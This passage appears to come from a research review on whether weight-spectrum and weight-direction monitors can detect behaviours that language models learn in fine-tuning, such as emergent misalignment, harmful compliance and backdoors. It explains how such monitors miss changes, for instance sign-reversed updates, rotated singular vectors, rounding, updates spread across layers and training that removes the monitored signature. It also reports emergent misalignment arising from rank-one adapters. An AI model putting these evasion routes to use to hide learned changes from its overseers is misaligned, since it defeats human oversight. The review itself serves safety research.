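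*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares the weight difference between the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with random differences of the same size. The base model solved 59.5% of a set of school maths problems and the instruction-following version 64.5%, though with a different prompt format. Adding Gaussian noise of the same size to the base model cut its score to between 4% and 5%. Adding a change with exactly the same singular values as the real difference, but random directions, cut it to 5.8%. The spectrum of a weight difference therefore does not determine whether the resulting model works.

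Altaf also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. One run used the dataset's original labels, and a control used the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the model trained on the original labels favoured the response labelled as better 65% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time, about chance. Yet the weight differences were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum.

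ΔW and −ΔW also have the same singular values, so a spectral monitor cannot distinguish an update that makes a model more honest from the same update with its sign reversed.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can teach skills while changing the spectrum of the weights especially little. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that the largest singular values were nearly identical before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that the leading directions barely rotated. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, distorted both. One comparison matched the two methods on maths performance, so how much a skill changes the spectrum depends on how the model learned it.

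*ISO* (2026) restored the base model's singular values after reinforcement learning but kept the new singular vectors, and most of the gains survived. Giving the base model only the new singular values did not produce comparable gains. A monitor that tracked only the singular values of the weights would therefore miss most of what the model learned from such training. The difference between the trained and base weights could still have outlier singular values, because rotating the singular vectors changes the matrix.

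The number of trained weights is also a poor guide to importance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning by adjusting only 13 numbers. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-weight model adjusts about 3 million. Each of the 13 numbers can scale a fixed pattern covering many weights, so the overall change can still be large, but it is limited to very few patterns.

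Rounding can also erase faint changes when the weights are saved. Developers often use a format called bf16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Altaf found that the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size. In the saved checkpoints, 52% of the weights were exactly the same before and after this stage. Only 3% of the singular values of the difference between the checkpoints were larger than rounding alone could produce.

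### Large changes that do little

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-weight model to write programs. A loose reward used only the tests with small inputs, which slow programs could pass, while a strict reward used every test. In one comparison on hard problems, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory after training with the loose reward, compared with 8.7% after training with the strict one.

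The two models' weights differed by similar amounts in nearly all 64 layers. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the models, swapping the first 16 and the last 16 had almost no effect on how often programs ran out of time. The middle 32 accounted for the whole shift, and eight of those for about half of it. So roughly half of the squared weight difference was nearly irrelevant to this behaviour. The difference was also far from low-rank, since its top ten singular values in each layer accounted for only 10–19% of its squared norm there.

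Weights can keep moving after behaviour has settled. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports this for a model that writes code, based on weight measurements from one layer. Late in training, the weights moved about 30% as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as they would have if the steps had been independent and of the same size, because successive steps partly cancelled. At the model's learning rate, that is still about 0.014 per weight. The cancellation may help a monitor that sums many updates, because noise then builds up more slowly than the theory assumes. It would make a persistent push easier to detect only if whatever confines the weights doesn't also hold back the push.

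A large change in a model's activations can also be harmless. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The dangerous answers made 7.4–26.4% of replies to unrelated questions misaligned, and the harmless ones at most 0.46%. In one model, the harmless answers still moved the activations 72% as far along the seven monitored traits as the dangerous ones did. With full fine-tuning, this movement reached its final size within ten steps, so after that its size did not show how far misalignment had progressed.

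The most concentrated weight differences in Altaf's experiments came from training on Wikipedia text with the words in random order. This text contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, but a single direction held 9% of the difference's squared norm in one model and 21% in another, compared with 4% and 8% for instruction data. An alarm based on concentration would have rated the scrambled text as the most suspicious.

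### Misalignment from one direction

In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment needs only a rank-one adapter. Such an adapter adds a constant multiple of uvᵀ, the outer product of two vectors, to one matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including rank-one adapters. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, fine-tuning one layer of a 32-billion-weight model also produced it.

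A rank-one change is not necessarily faint. Turner's setup multiplies the product of the adapter's matrices by 256, so small trained values can produce a large change. The spectrum is also uninformative here, because the weight difference has exactly one nonzero singular value from the first update that changes it, whether the adapter is learning good or bad advice.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested adapters of rank 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around rank 50, so lower rank does not always mean more misalignment. Other behaviours may depend on weak directions as well as strong ones. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found that the strongest directions of a preference-trained update carried the dominant behaviour. The weaker ones did little alone but seemed necessary for the full range of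 behaviour.

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, when the length of the gradient spiked and the adapter's direction suddenly turned. If these signs reliably came with misalignment, a developer could watch for them without testing behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the signs by training a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

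The model did become misaligned, but Turner's signs were unreliable. The rank-one adapter changed direction suddenly at about step 200 of the first phase, without a matching change in misalignment. In later phases its direction swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient length spiked only once, also near step 200, and Rao and colleagues considered that spike spurious. The evidence against Turner's signs is weaker than it could be, because Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's turn with misalignment scores from a separate rank-32 run.

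Other work also suggests that an abrupt onset is less universal. In most runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. The timing also varied in Schreiber and Goldstein's 40-step runs, where the last clean checkpoint came at step 8 in both affected runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 but at step 36 in the one affected run of its base version. Rao and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate any jump, because they counted a coherent answer as misaligned only if a judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. A gradual decline in scores could therefore look sudden once many answers fell below that cutoff.

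### Behaviour and spectrum at the same checkpoints

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) followed a harmless behaviour through 22 public checkpoints of two Pythia language models. An attention head is the part of a layer that selects which earlier tokens to read from, and some heads learn to read from the token just before the current one. Li used the weights alone to measure how much each head's query–key interaction depends on the order of the two tokens.

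In both models, the head's attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, while its rank on the weight measure rose from the lowest 4% of heads to the top 10%. Li concludes that the two changed together, as far as the checkpoints can show. If either led, it was probably the behaviour, which was already more than a third of the way to its maximum when the head still ranked near the bottom on the weight measure. The weight measure continued to rise long afterwards. Before the behaviour formed, Li could not reliably tell from the spectrum which head would develop it.

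Li also trained small networks with a penalty that removed this signature. The networks still learned the behaviour, though they took about 1.4 times as many steps, so a network can learn a behaviour without producing the signature that a monitor is designed to detect.

The evidence from grokking is similar. When Xu's networks generalised on nested brackets and on translating commands, the two largest singular values of the query weights were still close together. They separated much later, which Xu attributes to continued weight decay. On modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that one singular value came to dominate as the network generalised. The curvature of the loss began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps earlier, but it also grew moderately on tasks where the network never generalised.

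*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) examines compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to the behaviours that worry developers. Paul trained some adapters to favour responses that people had rejected as harmful and others to favour responses rejected as unhelpful, for 50 to 2,000 steps. A classifier scored each adapter from the sizes, shapes and directions of its spectra. Across 24 adapters, including ten healthy ones, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

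The correlation is hard to interpret. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the others from preference training, so the classifier may partly have recognised the training method. It also flagged the adapters trained to be unhelpful, which complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters and 26.6% for those trained on harmful responses. On adapters that Paul had constructed from activations instead of training them, the classifier failed completely and rated every one as healthier than any preference-trained adapter. (Those adapters no longer produced coherent text.)

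### Movement along a named trait

If the direction of a change is what matters, a developer can look for movement in a chosen direction instead of looking for an outlier. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger developed a way to do this in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of a trait and another on examples of its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get a weight vector for the trait.

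The subtraction removes what both copies learn. Suppose they end at (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number is a shared change in style and the second is the trait. Their difference, the trait vector, is (0, 2). A harmless later run that changes the weights by (4, 0) has a cosine of 0 with this vector. A run that changes them by (4, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.12. Without the subtraction, the cosines with (3, 1) would be 0.95 and 0.98, which are much harder to tell apart.

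Fierro and Roger built vectors for "evil" behaviour and compared them with the weight differences of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, cosine similarity distinguished fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment from controls, without anyone having to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this evidence as preliminary and lists the method among several with no reported null test, a check of how a method responds when nothing has changed. The comparison used the weights before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show how early in fine-tuning the method would detect a change.

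Even a small cosine between two weight differences can be informative. The weight differences from Altaf's two runs on the original preference labels, which used different random seeds, had a cosine of only 0.084. Unrelated random vectors with hundreds of millions of entries typically have a cosine below 0.0001. But one of these runs also had a cosine of 0.040 with the control, probably because that run and the control used the same pairs of responses. An alarm threshold therefore has to allow for similarity that comes from shared data.

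The cosine also falls when ordinary learning lengthens the weight difference, even if the movement along the trait vector stays the same. By the first-order relation, the inner product of the weight difference with a trait vector of fixed length is a better guide than the cosine to the effect on behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this linear picture can hold over a useful range. They treated the difference between their loosely and strictly trained models as a weight vector for writing slow programs. The failures changed smoothly as the weights moved from one model to the other, and for half that distance beyond either one. Much further out, the models increasingly failed to produce usable answers.

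The main limitation is that someone must name the trait beforehand and supply examples of it, so the vector may represent only misbehaviour that people recognise. Training might also produce the trait through different weights, or a model might misbehave because of how it reasons about a situation, without any stable trait. Knowing the direction greatly lowers the statistical limit on detection, but only for behaviours the developer has named.

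### Which comes first?

A spectral monitor gives early warning only if a learned direction becomes visible in the spectrum before it changes behaviour enough to matter. Suppose a behaviour appears once some score has risen by 6, and the strength θ of a change in one 4,096 by 4,096 layer grows steadily. If each σ of strength raises the score by 0.02, the behaviour appears at 300σ. The outlier appears at 64σ, about a fifth of the way there. If each σ raises the score by 0.2, the behaviour appears at 30σ, before the outlier does.

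A behaviour is harder to detect when the weight change behind it is spread over many layers. Effects on the score add up across layers, but each layer's weight difference has to pass the detection threshold on its own. With 32 equally sensitive layers, the effect that needed a change of 300σ in one layer needs only about 9.4σ in each, which is far below the threshold and too faint even for a test that pools evidence from all the layers.

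Experiments have found several orderings:

| Source | Outcome | Sign in the weights | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rising loss from an arithmetic fault | Updates use fewer directions | Sign first, by about 4,000 steps |
| Li | Attention to the previous token | Order-dependent share of the query–key interaction | Together |
| *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* | Generalisation on modular arithmetic | One singular value dominates | Together |
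| Xu | Generalisation on brackets and commands | Top two singular values separate | Outcome first |
| Rao and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | Adapter changes direction | No consistent order |
| *The Path Not Taken* | Skills from reinforcement learning | Top singular values of the weights change | Outcome with almost no sign |
| Paul | Harmful compliance after training to be unhelpful | Classifier flags the adapter | Sign with little change in outcome |

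The only clear case of early warning is the arithmetic fault. None of these experiments followed a deliberately hidden behaviour.

Activations may give earlier warning than weights for some kinds of learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe, a measure of how many directions a model's activations use. For every task that was hard for a model of its size, RankMe changed before the model learned the task, but for easy tasks there was no gap between the two. Responding to a single odd trigger word is probably an easy task for a large language model, so activations might give no early warning of a simple backdoor.
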